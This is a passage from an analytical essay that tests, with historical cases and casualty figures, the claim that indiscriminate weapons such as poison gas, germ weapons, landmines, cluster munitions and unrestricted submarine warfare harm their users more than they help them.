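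Fear of retaliation fits the broad pattern better. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas repeatedly in China, both against enemies who could not retaliate with gas. Japan never used gas in any sustained way against American or British forces. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders suspected that the Allies had them too, and by 1944 Allied bombers could have gassed German cities. The American general Omar Bradley later wrote that even a little gas on the Normandy beaches might have kept the Allies from holding them. If he was right, Germany gave up a chance to defeat the landings by not using gas.

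But Ethiopian and Chinese soldiers also had few masks, so the same cases fit the view that gas works only on the unprotected. The American Legion's *The World's Red Line* raises another difficulty by noting that in scores of wars, a state with chemical weapons did not use them even though its enemy had none. The United States was close to that position against Japan in 1945.

Gas also suits a fast-moving army badly, because the army has to cross the ground it has poisoned. This helps explain Germany's restraint in its quick victories of 1939 to 1941. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro adds, in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000), that many of the newest agents were not ready to deliver when the war began and that Germany ran short of raw materials. But the needs of a fast-moving army cannot explain why nobody used gas in the war's long fights over fortified ground,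 at Leningrad, Monte Cassino and Iwo Jima. Brigadier General Alden Waitt, quoted in the American Legion article, called gas "the most promising of all weapons" against Japanese cave defences.

Legro's own explanation, in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), is military culture, meaning an army's settled beliefs about how to fight. Armies that believed in the fast offensive saw gas as a nuisance and neglected it, even when it might have helped them. Cases where an army needed gas despite its culture and its fear of reprisals can test both explanations. In the summer of 1940, Britain expected an invasion and was vulnerable to reprisals from the air. Its leaders still planned to spray mustard gas on the landing beaches, so neither fear nor culture would necessarily have held them back in an emergency. But years of neglect had left them with little gas to spray, as Legro's account predicts.

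Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the cruelty and usefulness of gas do not fully explain why states came to treat it as a separate category of weapon. The Pacific war supports his argument. American troops burned Japanese soldiers out of caves with flamethrowers and napalm, which were about as cruel as gas, but left the gas in its depots. But the taboo was weakening. Hoosier Scientist's *Whys and Hows of Chemical Warfare in WWII* quotes the historian Barton Bernstein, who found that the bloody fighting was "eroding American repugnance" and that American leaders actively debated using gas on Japan, which surrendered before they had to decide.

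These explanations work better together. Culture and taboo left armies with small stocks of gas and little training in its use, which made starting a gas war unattractive against an enemy who could retaliate. Only part of this restraint supports Blanchard's position. Gas was awkward for an advancing army, but retaliation is an enemy's response, not a defect in the weapon, and the threat of it disappears when the enemy is weak.

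Even gas kept only for retaliation could harm the side that held it. In December 1943, German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs. More than 600 Allied servicemen and sailors fell ill, and over 80 died.

### Germs

Germ weapons have the same faults as gas in a worse form. A soldier infected with anthrax or plague may fight on for days before falling ill, so germs cannot help a commander who must take a hill by nightfall. By the time they work, the user's own troops may hold the hill. Sunlight kills many germs, and the rest go wherever the wind carries them. Contagious diseases can also spread back along roads and supply lines to the user's own side. Anthrax does not pass readily between people, but its spores last so long that the Scottish island of Gruinard, where Britain ran trials in 1942 and 1943, was off limits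 until 1990.

Japan is the main modern case of a country using germ weapons on the battlefield. In 1942 its army spread cholera, plague and other diseases in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, and Japanese troops then moved into the contaminated area. A captured Japanese soldier later said that some 10,000 of them fell ill and 1,700 died. These figures come from one prisoner, but a weapon that spreads disease would be expected to harm its user in this way. The attacks also killed many Chinese civilians.

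President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States on 25 November 1969 and ordered the stocks destroyed. He said the weapons' consequences were "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable". Government reviewers also pointed to the delay before germs take effect, their dependence on the weather and their small deterrent value compared with nuclear weapons. Some advisers worried that poorer states would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep a biological weapons capability.

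This is good evidence for Blanchard, because the stated reasons were largely military and no treaty yet banned possession. But it is weaker than it looks, because the weapon could kill and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads did not need it. Trials in the Pacific during the 1960s had shown that aircraft could spread germs over a wide area and infect test animals. Nixon also kept chemical weapons for retaliation and exempted tear gas, which American troops were using to drive Vietnamese fighters out of tunnels and bunkers. This pattern fits Watts's (2015) argument in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* that a weapon's effectiveness helps to decide whether regulation works.

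The Soviet Union drew the opposite conclusion. It signed the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. Ken Alibek, a senior manager who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the planners intended to load smallpox and plague into missiles aimed at distant cities. An ocean between user and target lowers L, at least until the disease spreads across it. The programme still harmed Soviet citizens when anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people.

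Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the Soviet germ weapons programme in 1992. The programme shows that a major power thought germ weapons were worth having, but it is weak evidence that they were, since nobody tested them in a war. Soviet officials suspected that the Americans were cheating too, and a bureaucracy of that size had its own reasons to continue.

### Gas against people without protection

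Gas was effective in the Iran-Iraq War, so it is not simply a bad weapon. Iraq began using mustard gas against Iran in 1983, and in 1984 it became the first state to use a nerve agent in battle. Iran relied on mass infantry attacks by soldiers who often had poor masks or none, and it had little ability to retaliate with chemical weapons. The gas caused tens of thousands of casualties.

Iraq also learned to keep L low. Nerve agents such as sarin evaporate quickly, so troops can enter the area soon after an attack. In April 1988 Iraq combined chemical attack with heavy artillery and armour to retake the Faw peninsula in less than two days, after Iran had held it for two years. The Iraqis also greatly outnumbered the defenders, so no one can say how much the gas added. But Iraq had five years to judge whether gas was worth using, and it used more as the war went on. In March 1988 it also gassed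 the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of civilians.

In Syria the targets were often civilians or fighters living among them. Chlorine is heavier than air, so it sinks into the cellars where people shelter from explosives. *Addressing the threat from chemical weapons use* (2026), by the Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), summarises one official finding that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 and injured dozens of civilians. The OPCW, based in The Hague, oversees the 1997 treaty against chemical weapons.

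A helicopter crew faces almost none of the danger that the British faced at Loos, so L was close to zero while H was high. The harm may even have helped the user. In April 2018 a chlorine attack on Douma, near Damascus, killed 43 people, and the rebels holding the town agreed to leave within about a day. They had already lost most of the surrounding area, so they might have left soon anyway. The Syrian government suffered for its gas attacks, but not enough to stop them. It gave up its declared stocks under threat of American bombing in 2013, and Western missiles struck its bases in 2017 and 2018.

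### Tear gas in the trenches of Ukraine

The largest recent body of reports comes from Russia's war in Ukraine. Russian drones drop grenades filled with CS or CN, two kinds of tear gas, into Ukrainian dugouts. Dunya News' *Ukraine says Russia steps up illegal use of tear gas* reported in April 2024 that soldiers without masks must then flee under fire or risk suffocating. *Addressing the threat from chemical weapons use* (2025), by Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, describes a video that a Russian unit posted that January. In the video, a grenade releases a cloud, the soldiers run for another dugout, and a drone with an ordinary explosive charge attacks them. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare.

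Russia denies using illegal munitions. Its envoy called the main evidence a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). Laboratories approved by the OPCW found the tear gas CS in samples from several sites, including a border post that a drone attacked in September 2024. Ukrainian investigators blamed Russian forces for that attack, and the OPCW judged the investigators' procedures sound. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) points out that the OPCW has not itself said who was responsible for the full range of incidents.

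In May 2023 a Russian battalion commander told state television that his men had used tear gas to "smoke out" Ukrainians, according to RUSI's *Have Chemical Weapons been Used in Ukraine?*. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services confirmed that Russia was also using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. The Dutch military intelligence chief called chemical attack "almost standing operating procedure", according to Reuters' *Russian use of chemical weapons against Ukraine 'widespread', Dutch defence minister says* (2025).

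Gas alone has killed few soldiers in Ukraine. By June 2025 Ukraine had counted 9,905 cases of chemical weapons use, and 2,591 soldiers had sought medical care. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) gives Ukraine's figure of at least three deaths directly from exposure. It adds, without giving a number, that conventional weapons killed far more soldiers after gas forced them out of cover. If so, gas is useful almost entirely because it exposes soldiers to bullets and drones. A count of gas deaths therefore understates the weapon's military value to its user, as it did in 1918, when armies gassed each other's gunners.

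The timing of Russia's chemical attacks in Ukraine also suggests that the weapons have military value. Ukraine's delegation told the OPCW in March 2026 that the attacks were not widespread in 2022 and that Russia gradually increased them when it failed to win quickly. Ukraine has an interest in the matter, but Reuters' *Ukraine war* reports that the US State Department gave a similar explanation in 2024, saying that Russia probably wanted to dislodge troops from fortified positions. Russia appears to have returned to a weapon it had renounced by treaty when its army faced a dug-in enemy.

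Yet this is a poor test of the argument about indiscriminate weapons. A drone can put a grenade into one dugout, the irritant disperses quickly, and few civilians are in a front-line trench. H and L are both small, and the use is unlawful because a treaty bans it outright, whether or not it endangers civilians. The drone has removed much of the old military objection to gas, which was that nobody could keep it where it was wanted, so armies' restraint now depends more on the ban.

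Ukraine's successive totals show how Russian use of chemical weapons has developed. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine provides The Hague with proof of Russian chemical weapons violations* (2025) gives the count for February 2025 and reports 844 cases in a single month that winter. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) gives the latest total, more than 14,000.

| Count up to | Cases so far, at least | Rough monthly average since the previous count | Source |
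|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 6,900 | – | Ukrainska Pravda |
| June 2025 | 9,905 | 750 | Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW |
| September 2025 | 10,950 | 350 | Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW |
| March 2026 | 12,500 | 260 | Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW |
| November 2026 | 14,000 | 190 | Dunya News |

These are military reports, and few have gone through a criminal investigation. By mid-2025 prosecutors had received more than 6,000 and verified 72. If the totals are roughly right, the pace of reported use has fallen by about three-quarters since the first half of 2025. *Over 13,300 cases of russia's use of chemical agents on the battlefield*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, nevertheless describes use in the first half of 2026 as "consistently high". Better masks, less complete reporting or a Russian preference for dropping explosives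 might explain a decline, but the published counts are not enough to tell which. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop in November 2026.

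## Landmines and cluster munitions: given up, then taken up again

Landmines and unexploded bomblets from cluster munitions, like gas when the wind turns, can harm the user's own troops. The danger arises when troops advance over ground that their own side has mined or shelled, and it can last for decades. Most states have renounced both weapons by treaty. Since 2025, however, five of Russia's neighbours have left the mine ban, one of them has also left the cluster munitions ban, and Ukraine has tried to suspend its obligations under the mine ban while at war. These reversals are strong evidence against Blanchard's claim, provided that the states want the weapons back because they work.

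### How the two weapons work

The victim of a landmine sets it off. An anti-personnel mine explodes under about 5 to 50 kilograms of pressure, or when someone catches a tripwire, so a child can set it off as easily as a soldier. An anti-tank mine needs about 100 to 300 kilograms, which usually spares people on foot but not a tractor or a loaded bus. These figures come from the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), a study of the weapon's military record. When the study appeared, mines from the Second World War were still causing casualties in Libya and Europe.

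Much of the harm to civilians comes from this long life. By the study's estimate, a person who walks across a traditional minefield has about a 10 per cent chance of stepping on an anti-personnel mine. If a hundred soldiers each crossed once on separate paths, about ten would step on a mine. A farmer who takes a new path across it every day has a 90 per cent chance of stepping on one within 22 days, because 0.9^22 is about 0.1.

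A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets, which can make the same weight of explosive lethal over a larger area. According to Washburn's notes, the lethal radius of a blast grows with the cube root of its energy. If a charge is divided into 64 equal bomblets, each has a quarter of the original lethal radius and a sixteenth of the lethal area, so together they cover four times the area of the single charge, as long as the blasts do not overlap. This helps against soldiers or trucks dispersed across a field, but in a town the user cannot confine the explosions to the one building that is a lawful target.

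Some bomblets fail to explode and then work much like mines. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), an audit of American mine use in the 1991 Gulf War, cites a US Army study from 2000 that put the dud rate of a common artillery bomblet at over 14 per cent. At that rate, nine of the 64 bomblets fail to explode, and the area covered falls by 14 per cent. A more reliable fuze therefore raises B and lowers H, just as better aim does. But a user who wants a lasting barrier has no military reason to shorten a mine's life.

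### The Red Cross looks for a battle that mines decided

In January 1994 the ICRC asked a group of national military experts about mines, and they agreed unanimously that the mine was a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. A month later the ICRC called for a total ban, and it then commissioned the 1996 study to see whether the historical record supported the experts' view. Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance, wrote the main text. The historian Geoffrey Best searched major military libraries for evidence, and officers from eight countries met in February 1996 to add their own cases and agree on conclusions.

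The ICRC examined 26 conflicts since 1940, from the fighting in the North African desert to the month-long war between Ecuador and Peru in 1995. It concluded that anti-personnel mines had "usually had little or no effect on the outcome of hostilities", and it found no conflict in which they played a major role in the result.

Rhodesia's border minefields are a clear example of mines failing. In the 1970s the government mined hundreds of kilometres of the border to keep guerrillas out. For a few months soldiers watched the minefields and could fire on anyone who tried to cross, but they could not keep this up along the whole length. Guerrillas with shovels dug through in about two hours. The government widened the belt from 25 metres to 300 metres and then to two kilometres, but guerrillas still got through.

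Mines also hurt the armies that laid them. In Korea, United Nations patrols were afraid to use the safe lanes through their own minefields and stopped at the edge, while Chinese soldiers dug up the mines for their own use. American forces in Vietnam lost many men to mines that were probably American in origin. In 1988 South Africa's army planned a 30-kilometre barrier in northern Namibia, then dropped the idea when its engineers worked out that an enemy could drive around it in half an hour.

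The study's evidence is weaker than its conclusion suggests. It used only open sources, and it notes that historians and military analysts had seldom thought the effects of mines worth recording. Its standard is also very demanding, since hardly any infantry weapon has decided a war on its own. A mine that costs a few dollars can be worth having if it delays an attack by an hour. General Sir Hugh Beach, a former British army engineer whom the study quotes in support, called the effects marginal but "not negligible". He thought they did not justify the human suffering, but that is a moral judgement and leaves the military value V positive.

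The study's case rests partly on the claim that attackers in modern armour clear mines with ploughs and rollers from inside their vehicles, so few soldiers are on foot for an anti-personnel mine to hurt. A 1994 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses for the Pentagon, cited by the ICRC, reasoned similarly. It said that anti-personnel mines would be highly useful only if the attackers got close, left their vehicles and assaulted on foot, and moved their infantry separately from their armour. It called this "an especially demanding set of assumptions about the nature of future warfare".

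The ICRC found that mines were very effective at driving civilians away, which counts directly against Blanchard. The threat of mines emptied Mapulenge, a village at the centre of a community of about 10,000 people in Mozambique, for four years, but a clearance team that worked there for three months found only four mines. Mines and rumours of mines also closed many of the roads in a 2,010-kilometre network where clearers found only 28 mines. The study says that such use has no military value, but its officers conceded that the value of mines to irregular forces for harassment "can be high". For a force that wants to empty a district, the harm to civilians is the purpose, and s is negative. The opposite is true for a government that needs those civilians' support, and the study reports that people sometimes blamed governments both for their own mines and for the insurgents' mines.

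### What the auditors found in the Gulf War

GAO had better records, though many were missing or contradictory. American forces took more than 2.2 million mines to the Gulf and reported using 117,634, about three-quarters of them anti-tank mines. All were of a newer kind with a timer meant to destroy the mine after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Aircraft dropped nearly all of them, along the flanks of American units, around an airbase that Iraq held and near places where Scud launchers might hide.

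The armed services had used almost 118,000 of these mines and did not know whether they had worked. The services could not show the auditors a single Iraqi casualty, wrecked vehicle or blocked movement that the mines had caused. The mines may still have had an effect, since a driver who sees a minefield and turns back leaves no wreck to count. The auditors expressly did not judge the usefulness of mines.

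The audit also corrects the ICRC's report that mines caused few if any Coalition casualties. Mines caused 81 of the 1,364 American casualties in the war (6 per cent), including 12 deaths. The services attributed these to Iraqi or unidentified mines, and none to American mines. Iraq's mines hurt some of the attackers but did little to slow the advance.

The best evidence on L, the harm to the user's own side, comes from the American commanders. According to a joint report after the war, they "were afraid to use conventional and scatterable mines" because the mines might kill their own troops. Their fear was justified, since the air force flew more than 35 mine-dropping missions without recording or reporting them, and army units later found themselves driving through the minefields. The timers were also less reliable than the Pentagon said. At its claimed failure rate of one in 10,000, about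 12 live mines should have been left over from the whole war, but a company that cleared one of Kuwait's seven sectors reported finding 1,977.

The Department of Defense replied that the audit rested on speculation and bad data. It said there was no evidence that American mines had caused any of the 142 casualties from unidentified explosions. It accused the auditors of confusing mines with other unexploded munitions, and said that a single war was too narrow a basis for judging the weapon. It also pointed out that the clearance company claimed to have found 746 mines of one type, although American forces had fired only 432 of that type.

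The last objection is fair, but the company's count contradicts the claimed failure rate even excluding the disputed type of mine. The company found 1,231 other mines, about a hundred times the number expected for the whole war. GAO answered that the Pentagon had offered no figures and had used the same company's data in a calculation for Congress. The Pentagon was right that one war, fought by an attacking army that controlled the air, cannot settle how much mines are worth to a defender. In its letter, it recommended other studies of mine warfare but gave no example of an American mine that had hampered the Iraqis.

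### American bomblets under American boots

Unexploded American bomblets caused almost as many American casualties in the Gulf as mines from every source, and more of the deaths.

| Cause of the explosion | US killed | US injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines, Iraqi or unidentified | 12 | 69 | 81 |
| Unexploded US bomblets | 22 | 58 | 80 |
| Other unexploded munitions | 0 | 16 | 16 |

In 1993, GAO counted at least 25 American deaths from American bomblets. The army blamed 16 of these deaths on troops mishandling the bomblets, which some soldiers had collected as souvenirs. But the army had not taught its troops to recognise the bomblets, and others died doing their jobs, including seven engineers who were clearing an Iraqi airfield.

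The duds also hindered American operations. The 1st Cavalry Division entered Kuwait by a route where American bomblets covered twenty miles of ground. Its tracked vehicles got through, but its supply trucks had to wait about five days while specialists cleared two lanes. An airborne corps had to move a forward command post because of duds from the air force's cluster bombs. One widely used type of rocket scattered 644 bomblets. A Pentagon document put their dud rate in the Gulf at 10 to 20 per cent, or roughly 64 to 129 duds per rocket.

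Army officials told the auditors that they had expected to use this rocket in Europe, where American troops would probably be defending against the Soviet Union and would not have to cross the ground they had hit. In Kuwait the army was attacking, so a dud rate that would have been tolerable in a defensive war in Germany became a serious nuisance.

Bomblets that failed to explode endangered civilians, but they also killed the user's own soldiers and held up its supplies, and some commanders became reluctant to fire them onto ground they might have to enter. Blanchard's argument depends on this mechanism. The army set out to make new bomblets more reliable but, according to GAO's 1993 audit, decided not to modify the ones it already had, so the old bomblets stayed in its arsenal with the same fault.

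### Minefields in Ukraine

An army rarely expects a minefield to destroy an attack by itself. The mines slow the attackers or push them into narrow lanes, and other weapons then hit them. As a rough formula, the attackers' losses to those other weapons are

losses = λ × D ÷ v

where λ is the number of vehicles the defenders destroy per hour, D is the depth of the minefield and v is the speed at which the attackers cross it. If λ is two vehicles an hour and the attackers clear 120 metres an hour, a field 120 metres deep costs them two vehicles and a field 500 metres deep costs them about eight. If nobody is firing, λ is zero and the mines buy nothing but time and whatever casualties they cause themselves.

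The formula fits the failures cited by the ICRC well. Rhodesia could not cover its minefields with fire. In 1991 American planners expected the 1st Infantry Division to need 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions, but it took two. The ploughs made v high, and weeks of bombing had left the Iraqis with little ability to exploit any delay.

In the summer of 2023 Ukraine attacked Russian lines in southern Ukraine. On 8 June a Ukrainian column with German-made Leopard tanks and American Bradley fighting vehicles got stuck in a minefield near Mala Tokmachka, and Russian artillery and helicopters hit it. Watling and Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute reported in September that the Russians had deepened their minefields from the 120 metres in their manuals to as much as 500, and that the Ukrainians were advancing by 700 to 1,200 metres every five days. Valerii Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's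 commander-in-chief, wrote in November that the Russians used drones to watch the minefields, find the teams trying to clear them and direct fire onto those teams.

These minefields were effective, but Russia also had more aircraft and artillery, and Ukraine had too few clearing vehicles. The ban also does not cover the mines that stopped the tanks, because it applies only to anti-personnel mines. Anti-personnel mines mattered more after Ukraine lost armour in the first weeks and turned to small groups on foot, with engineers crawling ahead to remove mines by hand. The ICRC had argued in 1996 that soldiers were unlikely to clear mines by hand in armoured warfare.

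Russia's own attacks changed in the same way. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines, and its defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, explained that Russia was now leading its assaults with soldiers on foot instead of armoured vehicles. Attacks on foot, the main condition that the Institute for Defense Analyses had thought demanding in 1994, had become normal in the war.

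### Cluster shells against ordinary shells

Supporters of cluster shells most often quote figures from Vietnam. In 2022 Dan Rice, an American adviser to Zaluzhny, urged the United States to send cluster shells to Ukraine and cited an American study of artillery in the Vietnam War. According to the study, killing one enemy soldier took 13.6 ordinary shells but only 1.7 cluster shells, an advantage of eight to one. That advantage is very valuable to an army short of guns and barrels, because it can fire fewer shells for the same effect.

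The ratio may not hold in Ukraine. Bomblets are most effective against people in the open, and a soldier in a dugout with a solid roof is much safer from them than from a large shell that can break the roof. After the first cluster shells arrived in July 2023, Ukrainian officers and American officials said the shells were working, but such statements are no substitute for a count of shells and casualties.

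The United States sent Ukraine cluster shells partly because they were better and partly because ordinary shells were scarce. President Biden said at the time that Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells and that American stocks were low too. Cluster shells were already in depots, so C in the sum was small, and the realistic alternative was often no shell at all.

The Pentagon said that the shells it was sending had a dud rate of no more than 2.35 per cent. One common American type carries 88 bomblets, so at that rate each shell leaves about two duds. At the rate of over 14 per cent found in the army's study from 2000, each leaves at least 12. Ukraine asked for the shells even though it was firing them onto its own land, where its soldiers might have to advance and its farmers would return.

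### Russia's neighbours leave the treaties

The 1997 Ottawa Treaty forbids its members to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

Finland joined the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention in 2012, although its defence planners believed they depended on mines. By 2015 it had destroyed well over a million of them, according to the convention's secretariat. Majamaa (2017), in *A Small Sacrifice for Security*, attributes the decision to a wider idea of security, in which a small country gains from a strong and cohesive international community. So Finland gave up its mines for a wider security benefit, not because they were useless.

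In June 2025 the Finnish parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave the landmine ban treaty (Counter-IED Report, *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*). Finland's withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026, two weeks after those of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and Poland's followed on 20 February. Lithuania had already left the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, a withdrawal that *Anti-personnel mines* (Droege, 2025) describes as unprecedented.

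Finland now wants about as many mines as it destroyed. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports that the army plans to buy a million from Finnish manufacturers for about €100 million, with production starting in 2028. There will be two types, both of which Finland had before it joined the ban. One sits above the ground, for instance on a tree, and has a tripwire. The other lies on or under the surface and explodes when someone steps on it. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, said that Ukrainians had told the Finns which types of mine were in use and how they affected the fighting, and that this was one reason for leaving the treaty.

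Anna Savolainen examined Finland's change of mind in *From expendable to indispensable?*, published in November 2026 by FOI, the Swedish defence research agency. She identifies several causes, including political shifts in the United States and Finland and Finland's demographic and economic conditions. In her account, the most important was that Finnish officials reassessed Russian strategy and tactics because of what they saw in Ukraine. In *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*, the president gave similar reasons, citing Finland's long border with Russia, which is outside the treaty, and the way Russia wages war. Savolainen also expects friction with Swedish forces, which remain bound by the ban.

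This is good evidence that Finland's army believes in mines, but weaker evidence that the mines work. No Finnish soldier has used one in this war, and the political shifts that Savolainen lists are unrelated to how well mines perform. The treaty's exit rule also encouraged states to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the state is at war at that point, it is delayed until the war ends. A government that thought it might need mines one day, even if it thought this unlikely, had to leave while it was still at peace.

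Ukraine could not do that. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war, which Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not allow. Global Rift reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of anti-personnel mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The ministry was justifying its own decision, so it is not a neutral source. But Ukraine had faced these mines for years, and it wanted to use them on its own territory, about a quarter of which may already contain mines or unexploded munitions.

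American policy on anti-personnel mines has reversed several times. By 2002 the United States allowed its forces to use the older mines without timers only in Korea. In 2020 the first Trump administration let commanders use mines with timers anywhere. In 2022 the Biden administration again ruled out anti-personnel mines outside Korea, but two years later it supplied them to Ukraine. In December 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had revoked the 2022 limits and ordered a new policy. The mines changed little over these years, so the policy changes are better explained by who was in office and whom they expected to fight.

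### The same mine against different enemies

The Red Cross has not changed its view. ICRC (2026) writes of "the myth of military advantage" and cites the minefields around Baghdad, which the invading coalition breached within hours in 2003 and which still injure civilians. It adds that a mine with a timer still explodes under whoever steps on it, and that timers can fail. The Baghdad example shows again how little mines achieve against a well-equipped attacker when the defence behind them is collapsing. It does not address Finland's case, because the Finns expect to defend their minefields and to face infantry.

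Tollefsen and Evans (2025), who head the ICRC units that deal with weapon contamination and with armed forces, argue in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* that new technology has greatly reduced the mine's military relevance. If a drone can find and attack an infantry squad, a defender has less need of a mine that the squad must step on. Antti Häkkänen, Finland's defence minister, has drawn the opposite lesson from the war in Ukraine. He said that drones had not replaced traditional weapons and that infantry remained very relevant, according to Ukrinform's *Finland plans to produce anti-personnel mines*. A drone needs a crew, a battery and usually a radio link, and fog or jamming can stop it, whereas a mine needs nothing once it is in place. But it is hard to tell how much mines add where drones are plentiful, because armies usually use the two together.

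The usefulness of mines also depends on terrain. Finnish officials say that mines suit their country, where attackers have to pass through forests and between lakes, and the army plans to combine anti-personnel mines with anti-tank mines and natural obstacles. An enemy cannot simply drive around such a barrier, as it could have done in Namibia. But mines can fail in snow. India found in 1962 that anti-personnel mines had no effect in the Himalayan snow and slid down the slopes, and according to American manuals, scattered mines are ineffective in deep snow. Attaching tripwire mines to trees partly avoids this problem.

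A defender on its own soil also bears most of the harm that its mines do to civilians. So s is high for Finland, but it still expects to gain because it is weighing that harm against a Russian invasion. Mikkonen told the Finnish news agency STT, in an article carried by Demokraatti, that the army would lay no live mines in peacetime, would know where its mines were after a war and would be able to clear them. The ICRC's history gives reason to doubt this, since armies under fire seldom kept accurate maps. It also reports that India and Pakistan, in their wars between 1947 and 1971, mapped their minefields and cleared them soon afterwards, with negligible civilian casualties, partly because most of the mines lay in farmland that both countries valued. But those wars were short and fairly static, which a war with Russia might not be. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines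 and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, the highest total since 2020.

Anti-personnel mines cannot distinguish a soldier from a child in any of these places, but their military value varied. They were a liability for the American army in Kuwait, while Ukraine and Finland were willing to leave or suspend a treaty to have them. Their value depended mostly on whether the army using them was attacking or defending, whether it could keep the minefield under fire, and whether the enemy came on foot.

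Finland has a lawful substitute that avoids the mine's inability to discriminate, which is not what it wants from the weapon. The treaty allows mines that a soldier sets off by hand after seeing the target, and Finnish troops already train with one, the Claymore, which throws shrapnel up to 50 metres, Space War reports. But a soldier has to stay within reach of enemy fire day and night to check who is coming. Finland has 5.6 million people and a border with Russia of more than 1,300 kilometres, so a large part of the banned mine's value to its army is that it works without that soldier, who could have told a soldier from a civilian.

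## Submarines: when keeping the rules would have removed the advantage

Finland's army wants mines because nobody has to watch them, which is also why the treaty forbids them. Submarines raised a similar problem in both world wars. They survive by staying hidden, but the law of naval war required them to surface before sinking a merchant ship. Submarines that broke this rule sank more ships and kept their own crews safer, which is the opposite of what Blanchard's claim predicts.

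### How a warship was supposed to take a merchant ship

In 1914 a warship could attack an enemy warship without warning, but rules called prize law protected merchant ships. The warship had to stop and search a merchant ship. If the ship belonged to the enemy or carried contraband (goods useful in war), the warship could capture it, and sometimes sink it after making sure that the people aboard were safe. The encyclopedia article *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (1914-1918-online, 2016) lists three ways of keeping them safe. The warship could take them aboard, send some of its own sailors to steer the captured ship to a friendly port, or put them into lifeboats close to land.

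A cruiser had the guns, the space and the spare sailors for this work. A submarine had no room for another ship's crew and could rarely spare sailors of its own, so the only practical option was to leave the crew in lifeboats, and many ships were far from land. A single shell hole could also stop a surfaced submarine from diving again.

Britain made surfacing more dangerous by arming merchant ships and sending out "Q-ships", which looked like harmless merchant ships but carried hidden guns. British ships also flew neutral flags, so a submarine captain could not reliably identify a ship through his periscope alone. 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare* concludes that these measures made it extremely hazardous for German crews to follow the rules. In the sum, obeying the law lowered B and raised L.

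Even so, submarines that kept the rules could do great damage. Once a ship had stopped, they could sink it with shells or explosive charges, which saved torpedoes. *Il Mediterraneo quale elemento del Potere Marittimo*, a volume of papers from a 1996 conference, describes great successes by surfaced boats that followed prize law in the Mediterranean in 1916. In July and August of that year U 35, under Lothar von Arnauld de la Perière, made the most successful patrol of either world war, sinking 54 ships totalling about 90,000 tons. It fired only four torpedoes, so it sank at least 50 of the 54 ships with its gun or explosive charges. But many of the ships were small sailing vessels, and the waters around Britain were much more dangerous for a surfaced submarine.

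### Three campaigns

On 4 February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone, where its submarines would sink enemy merchant ships without warning. Captains had orders to spare ships they recognised as neutral. On 7 May a submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them Americans. In August another sank the liner *Arabic* and killed three more Americans. After the United States threatened to break off relations, Germany promised to spare liners and moved its submarine campaign to the Mediterranean, where few Americans sailed.

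The navy tried again in March 1916, this time with orders to spare passenger liners. That month a submarine torpedoed the *Sussex*, a Channel ferry, and injured several Americans. After another American threat, Germany ordered its captains in April to follow prize law. The fleet's commander, Reinhard Scheer, was so disgusted that he withdrew his submarines from the war on trade. The navy resumed attacks on merchant ships around Britain in October, officially within the rules, and dropped the rules altogether on 1 February 1917.

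The monthly averages below combine German figures from the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Submarine Blockade* (1917) and the memoirs of the German minister Karl Helfferich, reprinted in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026), with the encyclopedia's German figures for 1917.

| Period | Orders to German captains | Average tons sunk per month |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 1915 | Sink enemy ships without warning, spare neutrals | 85,000 |
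| March–April 1916 | Sink enemy ships without warning, spare liners | 216,000 |
| June–July 1916 | Follow prize law, with almost no attacks on trade around Britain | 102,000 |
| October–December 1916 | Follow prize law, around Britain too | 406,000 |
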